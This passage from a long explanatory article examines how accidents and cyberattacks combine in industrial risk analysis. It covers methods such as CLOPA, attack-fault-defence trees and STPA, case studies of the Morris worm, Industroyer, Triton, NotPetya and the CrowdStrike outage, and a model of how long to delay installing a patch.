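The gap between 113 and 500 overstates the effect on the people near the reactor. If the engineers installed a safety system that met only the lower figure, the paper's formula gives about 1.8 overflows in a million years under the same assumptions about attacks. That is 80 per cent above the target, a serious error but far smaller than the hundredfold increase for the pressure vessel. The increase is smaller because the reactor calculation assumes that an overflow still requires the dike and the operators to fail, whereas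 the vessel calculation assumes that one successful attack removes every layer.

A second round of the design shows how accidental failures and attacks count towards the same limit on risk. Tantawy and colleagues supposed that the engineers secured the data link, which cut the chance of crossing it to 3 per cent, but that the new equipment raised the chance of a direct attack from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. The required reduction in risk rose from 500-fold to more than 640-fold. A safety system verified at 600-fold would have passed before the change but no longer met the requirement. The engineers could make it either more reliable or harder to attack, and CLOPA lets them compare the two options.

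### When safety and security measures affect each other

CLOPA treats attack and breakdown as two ways for the same equipment to fail. But measures against one can also change the risk of the other. Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, set out four possible relations, which they credit to Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou. The examples here use the pressure vessel:

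| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Neither measure affects the other | Rustproof paint on the vessel and a password on the payroll system |
| Dependence | One measure works only if the other does | The safety system protects the vessel only if intruders cannot rewrite its program |
| Reinforcement | A measure for one purpose also serves the other | Removing the data link stops both faults and intruders from crossing it |
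| Conflict | A measure for one purpose harms the other | A password on the emergency controls keeps intruders out but delays the operator |

Stoelinga and colleagues think that safety and security always depend on each other to some extent, because a broken lock doesn't keep attackers out, and a safety device can't protect people if an attacker can switch it off.

Conflict is the hardest relation to represent in a tree. Ordinary fault and attack trees are built on the assumption that a further failure or attack step never makes the system safer. A conflict breaks this rule, since requiring the password lowers one risk but raises the other. The tree therefore needs a NOT gate, so that the same fact can count as present on one branch and absent on another.

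Li and Hankin instead scored each state of a system. A state's safety score is the number of listed safe conditions it meets minus the number of unsafe ones, and its security score is calculated the same way. They applied this method to a hypothetical pipeline whose pump and valve must both switch off when the pressure is abnormal. If an attacker jams the connections that normally carry this command, a backup action can still stop the flow, but in their example a security patch accidentally blocks the backup. A measure like this patch creates a conflict between safety and security if it raises one score while lowering the other. The scores can show that a conflict exists but are a poor guide to its size, because every listed condition counts equally.

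Kolb and colleagues compared 14 modelling methods and found that none had introduced a new construct for the interaction between safety and security, or a new measure of it. Half combined fault trees with attack trees. Five could express all four relations, but sometimes only with a workaround. In attack-fault trees, for instance, the modeller has to express a conflict by setting an event's probability to zero whenever its opposite occurs. No one had tried the methods on a large system, and the biggest tree in the survey had 24 gates.

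Nicoletti and co-authors also concluded in 2023 that existing models put safety and security tools side by side, but that none represents precisely how the two interact, according to *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Diale and colleagues, 2025).

### Trees with defences, and trees that update themselves

Attack-fault-defence trees, which Soltani and colleagues introduced in 2024, add defences to the diagram. In the vessel's tree, a second login step could block the theft of the engineer's password. An inhibition gate represents this by stopping the event from spreading up the tree while the defence is active. A defence can fail because one of its own components breaks, so the tree can show how an ordinary fault, such as a crashed login server, reopens a route for an attacker.

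In 2025 Soltani and colleagues applied the method to a cloud service from Ascentio, an Argentine company, that lets satellite operators use ground stations on demand. They listed the minimal combinations of faults and attacks that would stop the service from sending commands or receiving data reliably. A combination is minimal if removing any one event would prevent the failure. Of the 22 combinations in their table, six had no effective defence. Human error, an insider attack or malware could each cause the failure alone.

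One defence worked by itself against an accidental software bug. Together with a tool that scans the outside software a program relies on, it also worked against a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with software before the customer receives it. If a safety team and a security team had drawn separate trees, each might have undervalued this defence, or both might have paid for it. Another defence was the only protection against ten of the 22 combinations, so its failure would raise the number of unprotected combinations from six to 16. These counts don't measure how much riskier the service would be, because the study assigned no probabilities.

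Large attack-fault-defense trees are hard to read, so *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for querying them. An engineer can use it to check whether a cyberattack alone is enough to cause a failure or whether an accidental fault must also occur. One example is Gridshield, which reduces the charging power of electric cars when the local grid is close to overload. The analysis suggested that a large-scale attack on Gridshield was unlikely without help from an insider. The study based this judgement on how many steps an outsider would need and gave no probabilities.

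An attack-fault tree describes a system in one configuration, and experts make mistakes when they draw large ones by hand. In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) address both problems with SAFT-GT, software that generates much of the tree from a description of the system's parts and data flows and regenerates it as the system changes. They built it into the control loop of a drone, where a message lost to a weak signal or to an attacker flooding the network might cause a crash. Their timing tests suggest that SAFT-GT is fast enough to run while the system operates.

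This could help against the waiting attacker. A tree that an engineer drew last year uses the safety system's average availability of 99 per cent. If the software regenerated the tree on the morning of a repair, it would show that the vessel had lost its third layer. The operator could then postpone a risky reaction or restrict access to the workstation for the day.

SAFT-GT takes the likelihood of each attack from a public score that predicts whether attackers will exploit a known vulnerability. Pekaric and colleagues preferred this to profiles of particular attackers because experts would have to write the profiles by hand, and incorrect profiles might give false confidence. But the score covers only published vulnerabilities and does not reflect how much anyone wants to attack a particular plant.

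The newer methods partly address the criticism in the surveys. They represent defences explicitly, and the satellite study shows one defence serving both purposes. They do less to address conflict. The satellite table lists defences only as remedies, never as possible causes of failure.

### Starting from unsafe commands

A tree starts from component failures and attacks, but a plant can have an accident without either. For example, a technician might take the vessel's safety system offline for a routine test while an operator in another room starts an unusually fast reaction. Both follow their instructions and every machine works as designed, yet the vessel has lost a layer of protection when it is most likely to need it.

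Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, looks for problems of this kind. It treats safety as a matter of control. The analyst lists the commands in the system and asks when each would be dangerous. For example, the controller might not give the command to open the vent when the pressure is high, or might give it too late or while people are standing near the outlet. It might also close the vent too soon. The analyst then works backwards to the possible causes of each case, such as a broken sensor or an operator looking at an old reading.

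STPA-Sec applies the same analysis to security, so it adds an intruder who forges the pressure reading to the list of causes. STPA-SafeSec examines safety and security requirements together. Kolb and colleagues illustrate the approach with a door. If someone turns the lock while the door is open, the bolt prevents it from closing, and anybody can walk in. The lock has worked correctly, so a search for broken parts would miss the danger.

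STPA suits combined accidents and attacks because the analyst can identify an unsafe command without first deciding whether anyone intended it. It also needs no attack probabilities, but this means it cannot show whether the vessel will burst once in a thousand years or once in a million, or which of two dangers to spend money on. Kolb and colleagues found that the work was still manual, so it depends heavily on the analyst's knowledge. They consider STPA better suited to discovering how safety and security affect each other than to documenting it. An engineer could therefore use STPA to find scenarios that a tree would leave out, then build a tree to compare their likelihoods.

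### Can anyone estimate the probability of an attack?

All the calculations above use a figure for how likely an attack is or how often one succeeds, and critics doubt that anyone can know it. Past attacks are a poor guide to future ones, and a plant that has gone 20 years without an attack may not yet have interested an attacker. Tantawy and colleagues concede that there are no agreed data on how often attacks succeed, as there are for equipment failures. They based their figures on their own penetration tests and a public vulnerability database, and offered them only as an illustration.

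They also suggest estimating the frequency of insider attacks from the number of employees with access and their working hours. This measures opportunity but reveals little about intent. They accept that nobody can accurately estimate the rate of attacks from the internet.

The objection is sound, but leaving attacks out does not avoid the problem. The usual LOPA calculation in effect sets their probability to zero. This is also an estimate, and for a connected plant it is almost certainly wrong. Engineers need a method that gives useful answers with poor data.

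One such method is to use a range. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack on the vessel is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. If one attack in ten succeeds, the yearly chance of an attack causing a burst is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Even the lower figure is ten times the accidental risk. Accidents would be the greater danger only if the yearly chance of an attack were below 1 in 100,000, so the owner has good reason to fix the shared workstation without knowing the exact number.

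A range is less helpful when the decision depends on where in the range the true value lies. In the CLOPA study, raising the probability of a successful direct attack by a tenth of a percentage point changed the required reduction in risk by about 15 per cent when attacks were unlikely to succeed. The same increase changed it by about 80 per cent close to the point where no safety system would be good enough. Tantawy and colleagues therefore advise designers to stay well away from that point. This is sensible advice, but a designer with only a rough idea of the probabilities may not know how close the plant is to it.

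Analysts can also be explicit about how little they know, and Stoelinga and colleagues propose three ways to do this. These methods don't supply information that the experts lack, but they make it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement. Bayesian reasoning starts with an expert's estimate and revises it as evidence arrives. Fuzzy logic works with degrees, so an analyst can call an attack "fairly likely" without giving a precise percentage. Dempster-Shafer theory lets the analyst leave some belief unassigned when the evidence does not favour either answer.

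An attacker's costs are often easier to estimate than their intentions. The owner of the vessel may have no idea who would want to burst it, but can still ask who has $50,000 and three months to spare, and whether a change to the workstation would raise the cost of the attack to $500,000. These estimates also go out of date. The ARTEMIS experiment measured a fall in the price of competent searching for weaknesses, which would make many attack steps cheaper even if nothing changed at the plant.

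Game theory goes further by modelling how the attacker responds to the defence. Suppose the plant's security staff can watch only one of two routes to the workstation at a time, and an attack on the watched route always fails. On an unwatched route, stealing a password works 20 per cent of the time and bribing a contractor works 10 per cent of the time. If the staff always watch the same route, the intruder will use the other. But if they choose at random and watch for stolen passwords two thirds of the time, each route works only about 6.7 per cent of the time, so the intruder gains nothing by switching.

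The staff can work this out without knowing how often anybody attacks, but they need to know how well each route works when nobody is watching. They also have to keep the day's choice secret, because an intruder who learned it could wait for the right day. Stoelinga and colleagues want to add such games to the combined analysis of safety and security and include time, so that attacker and defender can respond to each other's moves. Even then, an engineer who has to prove that the vessel will burst no more than once in a million years would need an estimate of how often somebody will attack.

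## How do attackers' own mistakes change the damage?

In an attack-fault tree, each attack step has a probability of success. Defenders stop some steps, but others fail because the attacker's software has a bug. Attackers often write this software in a hurry and seldom have a copy of the plant or network to test it on.

A bug in the code that breaks in or does the damage usually makes an attack weaker than the attacker hoped, but a bug in the code that limits the attack may make the damage much greater. The first major worm on the internet had bugs of both kinds.

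### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989, *With Microscope and Tweezers*). The worm guessed passwords, took advantage of computers that trusted one another without a password, and exploited flaws in two common programs. One flaw was a buffer overflow like those described earlier, which the worm triggered with a 536-byte message.

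Morris wanted to demonstrate that network security was inadequate, according to the Second Circuit appeals court in *United States v. Morris* (1991). He meant his worm to spread widely but use little computing time, so that nobody would notice it. Eichin and Rochlis found that the worm made no attempt to destroy data. Yet many infected computers slowed down until they could do no other work, and some crashed.

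Infected machines slowed down because the Morris worm infected them again and again. Each copy used some processor time, so Morris had to stop copies from piling up. In *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988) reconstructed how he tried to do this. If a newly arrived copy found another on the same machine, the two exchanged random numbers, and which one quit depended on whether the sum was odd or even. But an administrator could have exploited this rule by running a harmless program that posed as a copy and made the real ones quit. To prevent that, Morris made one copy in seven skip the check and keep running.

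Only one in seven new copies became permanent, but those copies made more copies. Suppose, for illustration, that each permanent copy breaks into one already infected machine every ten minutes. Each break-in adds a seventh of a permanent copy on average, so the number of permanent copies doubles in a little under an hour. A network that began with one permanent copy on each machine would have about 600 on each after eight hours, if the machines could still run them.

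Morris expected restarts to clear the copies, since people typically shut a computer down every week or two. At the pace in this example, a copy makes about 1,000 break-ins in a week. For weekly restarts to keep up, only about one of those 1,000 could leave another permanent copy, so one in seven was too high by a factor of well over 100. The security researcher Steven Bellovin later said that Morris "didn't do the arithmetic right on the exponential growth", as the German computing magazine Computerwoche reported.

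The other six out of every seven copies often failed to quit too. Eichin and Rochlis explain that when several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds of each other, each looked for an established copy, found none, and tried to become the one that listened for newcomers. One succeeded, and the rest ran into an error, after which no later copy could make them quit. The exchange of numbers could also time out on slow machines, which most needed the check. Even a copy that was due to quit tried a round of passwords first.

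Other mistakes limited the worm. It carried versions for two makes of computer, VAX and Sun, but the buffer overflow worked only on the VAX. Spafford asked three graduate students to write the missing Sun attack, and they did it in under three hours. The worm could also break in by email, but it waited only two minutes for the message to take effect, and busy sites often processed mail only every 30 to 90 minutes. An error in another routine kept the worm from attacking machines on its own local network by that route. Spafford concluded that the worm could have been much more virulent if its author had been more experienced or less rushed.

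The overload also exposed the worm, because administrators noticed that their machines had slowed down and looked for the cause. In less than 12 hours, a group at Berkeley had published interim steps to stop the spread. Eichin and Rochlis consider the faulty reinfection check critical to the worm's eventual failure. The bug therefore made the attack more disruptive but shorter. If the check had worked, the worm might have stayed on many more computers for weeks without disturbing anyone.

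Morris soon realised that the worm was out of control and wanted to end the attack. He contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous message at 3:34 the next morning explaining how to stop the worm. But a mail relay that was out of service for most of the crisis held the message for 20 hours, and it did almost no good.

Spafford wrote his analysis within weeks, when Morris was only the alleged author, and had to infer the author's intentions from the code. He reasoned that someone who did not care about overloading computers would not have included mechanisms to limit the worm's growth. Their presence suggested "a lack of understanding rather than indifference". The appeal court's account of Morris's aims is consistent with Spafford's inference.

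Morris's aims did not excuse him. The Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove that he intended to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended to cause a loss. The estimated cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. The trial court had sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. In the first section's terms, the break-in was a deliberate fault, and much of the harm came from an accidental fault inside it.

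### Reversed addresses in Kyiv

On 17 December 2016, attackers cut off the supply from Pivnichna, an electricity substation in the Kyiv region. The outage lasted about an hour and affected about 200 megawatts, a fifth of Kyiv's consumption, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes. The security company ESET later described malware that it named Industroyer and that another company, Dragos, calls CrashOverride. ESET considered it highly probable, but not certain, that the attackers had used this malware to cause the outage, according to a review by E-ISAC, a US information-sharing centre for the electricity industry, and SANS, a security training organisation.

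In 2015, attackers caused blackouts in Ukraine that lasted up to six hours. In 2016 they used far more elaborate software, Industroyer, but caused a much shorter outage. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) describes Industroyer as the first malware known to target a power grid, but judges its direct effects unimpressive compared with what it could have done. A coding error may explain part of the difference.

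The malware first opened circuit breakers, which cut the power. After a fixed delay, another component deleted configuration files and left Windows computers unable to restart. A separate tool then attacked the substation's protective relays.

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line or transformer. If a tree falls across the line, the current may rise to many times its normal level. The relay then signals a circuit breaker to open within a fraction of a second, before the equipment overheats or breaks apart. Without the relay, an ordinary short circuit could destroy a large transformer, which may take many months to replace.

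The relay tool exploited a vulnerability, public since 2015, that let a specially made message stop certain Siemens relays from responding. The attackers had written their targets' network addresses into the tool, but Slowik (2018) found that the code reversed the order of the parts of each address, and the relays went on working. A message meant for 10.20.30.40, for example, would have gone to 40.30.20.10.

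Joe Slowik believes the blackout was meant to be only the first stage of the attack. With the control computers wiped, operators would have had to restore power without a clear view of the grid, probably by closing breakers by hand. If the relays had also been disabled, any dangerous surge of current would have flowed through unprotected equipment, so the operators' attempt to restore power could itself have caused the physical damage.

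This is an inference from what the components did and the order in which they ran, since the attackers' plans are not public. Dragos itself calls it the "most-likely intention". The relay tool may have had a more modest purpose, such as slowing the recovery, which was apparently also why files were deleted. Even with the right addresses, disabling the relays would have caused damage only if an abnormal current had occurred while they were down and no backup protection had interrupted it. It is therefore unclear whether the bug prevented damage to Kyiv's transformers or only some extra work for the engineers.

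Complicated sabotage gives attackers many chances to make such a mistake. If a plan has ten steps and each works 90 per cent of the time, the whole plan works only about 35 per cent of the time, assuming the steps are independent. But defenders should not rely on such mistakes, because a programmer can correct a reversed address in minutes. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, Dragos' first public report on the malware, warned that the malware's makers had built it as a framework for attacking grids in other countries too.

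### Triton and the key left in place

In 2017, attackers aimed the Triton malware at equipment with a similar purpose, the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system used Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric.

The intruders first had to reach the controllers. In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, Schneider executive Kling said the plant had connected its safety system to a part of the company network that outsiders could reach. The intruders then broke into a Windows workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers.

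A physical lock should have stopped them at that point. Each controller has a key on its front panel. With the key in the "program" position, an engineer at the workstation can change the controller's program, so Schneider tells its customers to turn the key back and remove it when they finish. At this plant, somebody had left keys in the program position. The podcast Darknet Diaries puts the number of controllers at six and blames laziness, because the walk from the control room took ten minutes. That explanation is a guess, but it is plausible because leaving the key in place saved a walk each time a controller needed a change and seemed to do no harm.

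Chemical Processing's *Hackers Compromise Safety System In Saudi Cyberattack* (2018) reported that the malware also used a controller bug that Schneider had not known about. The attackers thus took advantage of at least three mistakes by other people (the network connection, the key and the bug) before making one of their own.

In June 2017 a flaw in the attackers' code set off a safety system, which shut down the plant. Investigators took the shutdown for a mechanical fault. In August several more systems tripped and the plant shut down again. This time the owners called in outside investigators, who found the malware, according to an article circulated on the InfoSec News mailing list.

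The June mistake could have exposed the attackers, much as the overload had exposed the Morris worm. Instead they stayed in the network for another two months and ran their programs several more times. Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the August shutdown, said that Schneider had attributed the June shutdown to a mechanical failure (Dark Reading, *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*). He called the June investigation "insufficient" and a missed opportunity to prevent the second shutdown (CyberScoop, *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented*, 2019).

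Schneider's Kling instead said that "a series of missteps" by the customer had made the attack possible. The company had a commercial reason to stress its customer's mistakes, but Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that Dragos also found the key in the program position and the safety system connected to the operations network. Kling and Gutmanis can both be right because they describe different stages of the attack.

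The August shutdown began when the altered code failed a validation check, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). FireEye, the security company that investigated the intrusion, traced the failure to a comparison between redundant processors inside the controller. Each controller has three processors that run the same program, so if one breaks, the other two can outvote it. An attacker can use the same exploit on all three but must alter every copy consistently. The Triton attackers did not, and a check meant to catch broken hardware stopped the process safely.

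It is less clear what would have happened if their code had worked. A disabled safety system does no harm until something else goes wrong. The attackers could have waited for an ordinary malfunction or used a second piece of malware to cause one. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, called combining Triton with software that disrupts the plant itself the "logical next step" for attackers, according to Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*. This suggests that Triton was necessary but not sufficient for a disaster.

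Some safety engineers thought the press exaggerated the danger. In *Saudi Arabia Cyber Attacks*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, Mostia (2018) called one newspaper article "doom and gloom". He accepted that the attack was serious, but pointed out that the plant had broken basic rules of safety-system design, such as by sharing engineering terminals between its ordinary controls and its safety system. A plant that followed the rules would have been a harder target. His criticism is reassuring only if most plants follow them, and the rule against leaving a key in the lock is easy to break. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised operators to set an alarm that shows whenever the key is in the program position.

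### Did NotPetya spread by mistake?

The outages in Kyiv and Saudi Arabia seem to have done less damage than the attackers wanted. NotPetya, which appeared in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, may have done more than its creators wanted. They had taken over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies use to file Ukrainian taxes, and sent the malware to its customers disguised as an ordinary update.

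Once inside an organisation, NotPetya spread through the internal network by exploiting Windows vulnerabilities for which Microsoft had issued a patch in March. It also stole passwords from each computer's memory and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched machine could endanger many patched ones. It then encrypted each infected computer's files and demanded a ransom. Paying was useless because the attackers could not have worked out a key from the identification code on the victim's screen, which was random. Most researchers concluded that the ransom demand was a disguise and that the attackers wanted to destroy data.

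Many foreign companies had offices in Ukraine that shared internal networks with their offices elsewhere. NotPetya spread through such connections to the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among others. It also infected companies in Russia, including the oil company Rosneft.

The usual estimate of the total damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg for *Wired* in 2018. Greenberg also listed the losses of six large companies:

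| Company | Loss (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Merck | 870 |
| FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT Express | 400 |
| Saint-Gobain | 384 |
| Maersk | 300 |
| Mondelēz | 188 |
| Reckitt Benckiser | 129 |

These add up to about $2.3 billion, less than a quarter of the total. The rest would have to come from many other organisations, in Ukraine and elsewhere, and has no public breakdown. The company figures are also uncertain. Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, well above the loss in the table. The $10 billion is therefore best treated as a rough official estimate.

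The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility. In October 2018, ESET researchers published what they called the first evidence linking Industroyer to NotPetya (cited in Haji, *Industroyer*). If the link is right, the same group was behind Industroyer, which did less than it could have, and NotPetya, which reached far beyond its apparent target.

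Some evidence suggests that the worldwide spread was a mistake. The attackers chose a Ukrainian tax program as their way in, and NotPetya scanned mainly internal networks for new victims rather than scanning the internet at random. The attackers may have expected most of the damage to stay in Ukraine. A Russian state group would also have had little obvious reason to attack a Russian oil company.

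Spafford's test for the Morris worm suggests the opposite. He looked for mechanisms that would have limited the damage, and NotPetya had none that confined it to one country, though the attackers could have built one. ESET found that the back door in M.E.Doc collected each company's official identification number, so the attackers could tell their victims apart. They also had a recent warning, because the WannaCry malware had spread around the world only six weeks earlier using one of the same Windows exploits. And any foreign company that paid taxes in Ukraine might well have used M.E.Doc.

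The attackers' indifference therefore explains the spread better than a coding error does. They may have misjudged how far NotPetya would go, but they could hardly have been sure it would stay in Ukraine, and they released it anyway. Some analysts go further and suggest that it was a deliberate warning to companies that did business there. If it was, the infections in Russia suggest that the attackers aimed it carelessly.

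### Normal accidents in cyber operations

NotPetya's creators took few precautions, but even a more careful attacker might have failed to predict where it would spread. A 2023 article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* makes this argument using Perrow's theory of normal accidents. It concludes that offensive cyber operations, which are attempts to disrupt, degrade or destroy someone else's computer systems, are more likely to have unintended effects than their planners sometimes assume.

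The article disputes some military planners' belief that enough testing can confine an operation to its target, because a test can cover only the interactions that somebody has thought of. The complex, tightly coupled systems that Perrow described have too many possible interactions for anyone to check them all, and an attacker usually knows less about such a system than the people who run it.

The article looks for these conditions at three levels, using past incidents and 14 interviews, mostly with cybersecurity specialists in Europe and the United States. The lowest level is technology. Infrastructure often depends on old software that nobody fully understands and that operators cannot easily take out of service to replace. In 2017, WannaCry affected about 200,000 computers in more than 100 countries. It disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts, partly because hospitals had not patched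 a known vulnerability and some still used Windows XP.

Attackers can also fail to foresee effects at the level of the organisation. In 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, with ransomware that reached only its office network. The company stopped the pipeline anyway because it could not operate without those office systems. An attacker who studied only the pumps and valves would not have expected this. According to one specialist, the general problem is that everyone knows their own part but no one sees the whole.

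Many organisations depend on the same supplier. In 2021, criminals attacked users of a remote management program made by Kaseya. They directly affected fewer than 60 of its customers, but many of these managed computers for other businesses, so the attack spread to more than a thousand companies. Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain, could not take payments and closed its 800 shops for almost a week.

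These cases show that damage can spread widely through shared systems, but they are weaker evidence of what the attackers intended. The criminals in the Kaseya case may have chosen a central supplier to reach many victims. One specialist suspected that WannaCry's creators had meant to attack a single organisation and had made a subtle mistake in the code, and noted that they earned little from the ransoms. But this explanation was one person's guess, and a worm that spread so widely would look much the same whether or not its creators had planned it.

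The choice of cases also makes it hard to say how often attacks escape control. Operations that stay within their target or fail completely may remain secret, while a worm that closes hospitals becomes widely known. The article shows that unintended spread can happen and explains why testing may not prevent it.

The theory also allows for unexpected effects that are smaller than the attacker intended, because a complex system can frustrate an attack. The Triton attackers may not have understood the safety controllers well enough to alter them without setting off a shutdown. A government that plans an operation should therefore expect a wide range of outcomes, including complete failure, and should worry most about code that spreads by itself. A bug in a tool aimed at one substation will probably make the attack fail, but a bug in a worm can affect thousands of machines.

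The article focuses mainly on how the victim might respond. Several countries have said they may answer a serious cyberattack with military force. A government that loses hospitals or electricity may not know that the attacker was aiming at something else, and may not care. It could then retaliate against the attacker for damage that nobody ordered. Earlier researchers often judged the risk of escalation to be low, but they mostly considered deliberate escalation.

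The article argues that governments should take unintended escalation seriously even when the original damage is not catastrophic. It explicitly does not claim that a cyber catastrophe is likely or close. It notes that most offensive operations have remained below the level of armed conflict, and that the effects of those in Russia's war against Ukraine had so far been relatively limited.

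## Can defending against attackers cause accidents?

A security program needs much of the access that an attacker would want. To catch malware, it has to watch every other program and be able to stop any of them. Many Windows security products therefore run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware. If a word processor tries to read memory it isn't allowed to use, Windows closes the word processor. If code in the kernel does the same, Windows stops the whole computer, because it can no longer rely on the kernel's data.

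Security products also change often, and on many machines at once. Vendors send out descriptions of new attacks soon after discovering them, and customers' computers usually install these without waiting for approval. Patches for ordinary software carry similar risks. A patch may alter a program that has administrator privileges, and it can reach millions of machines within days. The people who write and install it are often in a hurry because attackers may already know about the flaw it fixes. A mistake in either kind of update can cause a common-cause failure, such as stopping a hospital's main server and its spare at the same time.

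### The 21st field

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of CrowdStrike's customers run essential services. The crashes halted airlines and disrupted hospitals and government agencies, TechTarget reported.

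CrowdStrike's product includes a program called the sensor, which runs on customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated it. New versions of the sensor's code went out in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Smaller files, which specified the suspicious behaviour the sensor should look for, went out all at once. CrowdStrike classed these files as configuration data, not code.

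In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect attacks through named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The definition of this feature listed 21 fields for the sensor to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). This defect did no harm for almost five months because every file in that period allowed any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never checked it.

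One of the additions CrowdStrike released on 19 July required the sensor to check the 21st field for specific content. The sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of only 20, so it read whatever lay in memory beyond the end and treated it as the address of the missing value. The address was invalid, and because this happened in the kernel, Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had tested the feature several times. All 12 of its automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st field, so they missed the defect. A stress test in March missed it for the same reason, because it used a file designed to match any possible value. Four files then worked normally on customers' machines in March and April, which made the engineers more confident than they should have been.

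The last safeguard was a program called the Content Validator, which checked each new file before release. It compared the file with the feature's definition, which wrongly specified 21 values. Engineers wrote the file with a tool that relied on the same definition, so the file and the check shared the same mistake. CrowdStrike did not test the new file on a working sensor before releasing it, though a test on a single computer would probably have exposed the fault.

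### Repair by hand

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it reached an average of about 109,000 of the affected computers a minute. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did little for those that had already crashed. The file was still on their disks, and the sensor's kernel driver loads early in startup to catch malware that also starts early. Many computers therefore crashed, restarted and crashed again before they could download a correction.

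Somebody had to start each of these computers in a limited mode that did not load the driver, then delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explained that the work had to be done by hand unless an organisation's administrators could automate it. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help.

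More than 97 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online by 24 July, and about 99 per cent by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). These figures make the repair look faster than it was because they compare all the company's Windows sensors, including those on computers that never crashed, with the week before.

CrowdStrike announced early on that the outage was not a cyberattack, but CISA warned the same day that criminals were using it for phishing, and some offered malware disguised as a repair tool. The outage made this kind of fraud easier because many worried people were looking for a fix, and a fake one looked hardly stranger than the genuine instructions, which were to start the computer in an unusual way and delete part of its security software.

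Attackers may also have learned from the outage. According to SC Media UK, Hans de Vries of the EU's cybersecurity agency called it "an interesting lesson for the bad guys", who had seen a single mechanism start the whole process. NotPetya's creators had already used an accounting program's update system to spread their malware. A security vendor's update system would also give an attacker access to the kernel.

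Joe Weiss, an industrial control engineer, thought customers shared the blame. In Control Global's *CrowdStrike, SolarWinds and Stuxnet demonstrated the cyber fragility of IT and OT* (2024), he argued that plant operators should have tested the update separately and waited at least several days before installing it. This is good advice for plants, but customers could delay only new versions of the sensor. CrowdStrike gave them control over the smaller files only after the outage. Before then, a cautious plant owner's main choice was whether to run such software on control-room computers at all.

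### How long should a patch wait?

Waiting several days also gives attackers more time. A small model, using only illustrative figures, shows how an owner might balance the two risks.

Suppose an untested patch has an 8 per cent chance of causing an outage that would cost $2 million, an expected loss of $160,000. Each day of testing halves the remaining risk of an outage, but until the owner installs the patch, attackers can use the flaw it removes. If attackers have a 0.03 per cent chance each day of succeeding, and a successful attack would cost $10 million, each day's delay adds an expected loss of $3,000. The table gives the total expected loss for this case and for two faster kinds of attacker.

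| Days of testing | Expected loss from a faulty patch | Total if the daily chance of attack is 0.03% | Total if it is 0.3% | Total if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $160,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| 1 | $80,000 | $83,000 | $110,000 | $180,000 |
| 2 | $40,000 | $46,000 | $100,000 | $240,000 |
| 3 | $20,000 | $29,000 | $110,000 | $320,000 |
| 5 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $155,000 | $505,000 |
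| 7 | $1,250 | $22,250 | $211,250 | $701,250 |

The best delay before installing a patch lasts until another day of testing would prevent less harm than another day of exposure would cause. This is five days against the slowest attackers and two against faster ones. Against the fastest, the owner should install the patch at once.

Faster attackers therefore cause more accidents, even for an owner they never attack. An owner who tests the patch for five days accepts a 0.25 per cent chance that it will cause an outage. One who installs it untested accepts an 8 per cent chance, 32 times as high, though both have made the best choice available to them.

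The best delay also depends on what the computer does. If an outage at a chemical plant would cost $20 million instead of $2 million, the best delay against the middle group of attackers rises from two days to five. This supports Weiss's advice for industrial sites, but not for an office email server. The owner may also be able to lower the daily risk during testing, for example by disconnecting the vulnerable machine from the internet.

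In the model, the risk of attack is the same every day. In practice it may jump when somebody publishes an exploit, so an owner halfway through testing may have to stop and install the patch. The model also covers only one patch. If each security fix had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something important, independently of the others, the 172 fixes that Microsoft issued in October 2025 would have had about a 1.7 per cent chance of causing at least one such failure. For the 1,411 fixes of October 2026, the chance would have been about 13 per cent. The same number of testers would also have only about an eighth as much time for each fix.

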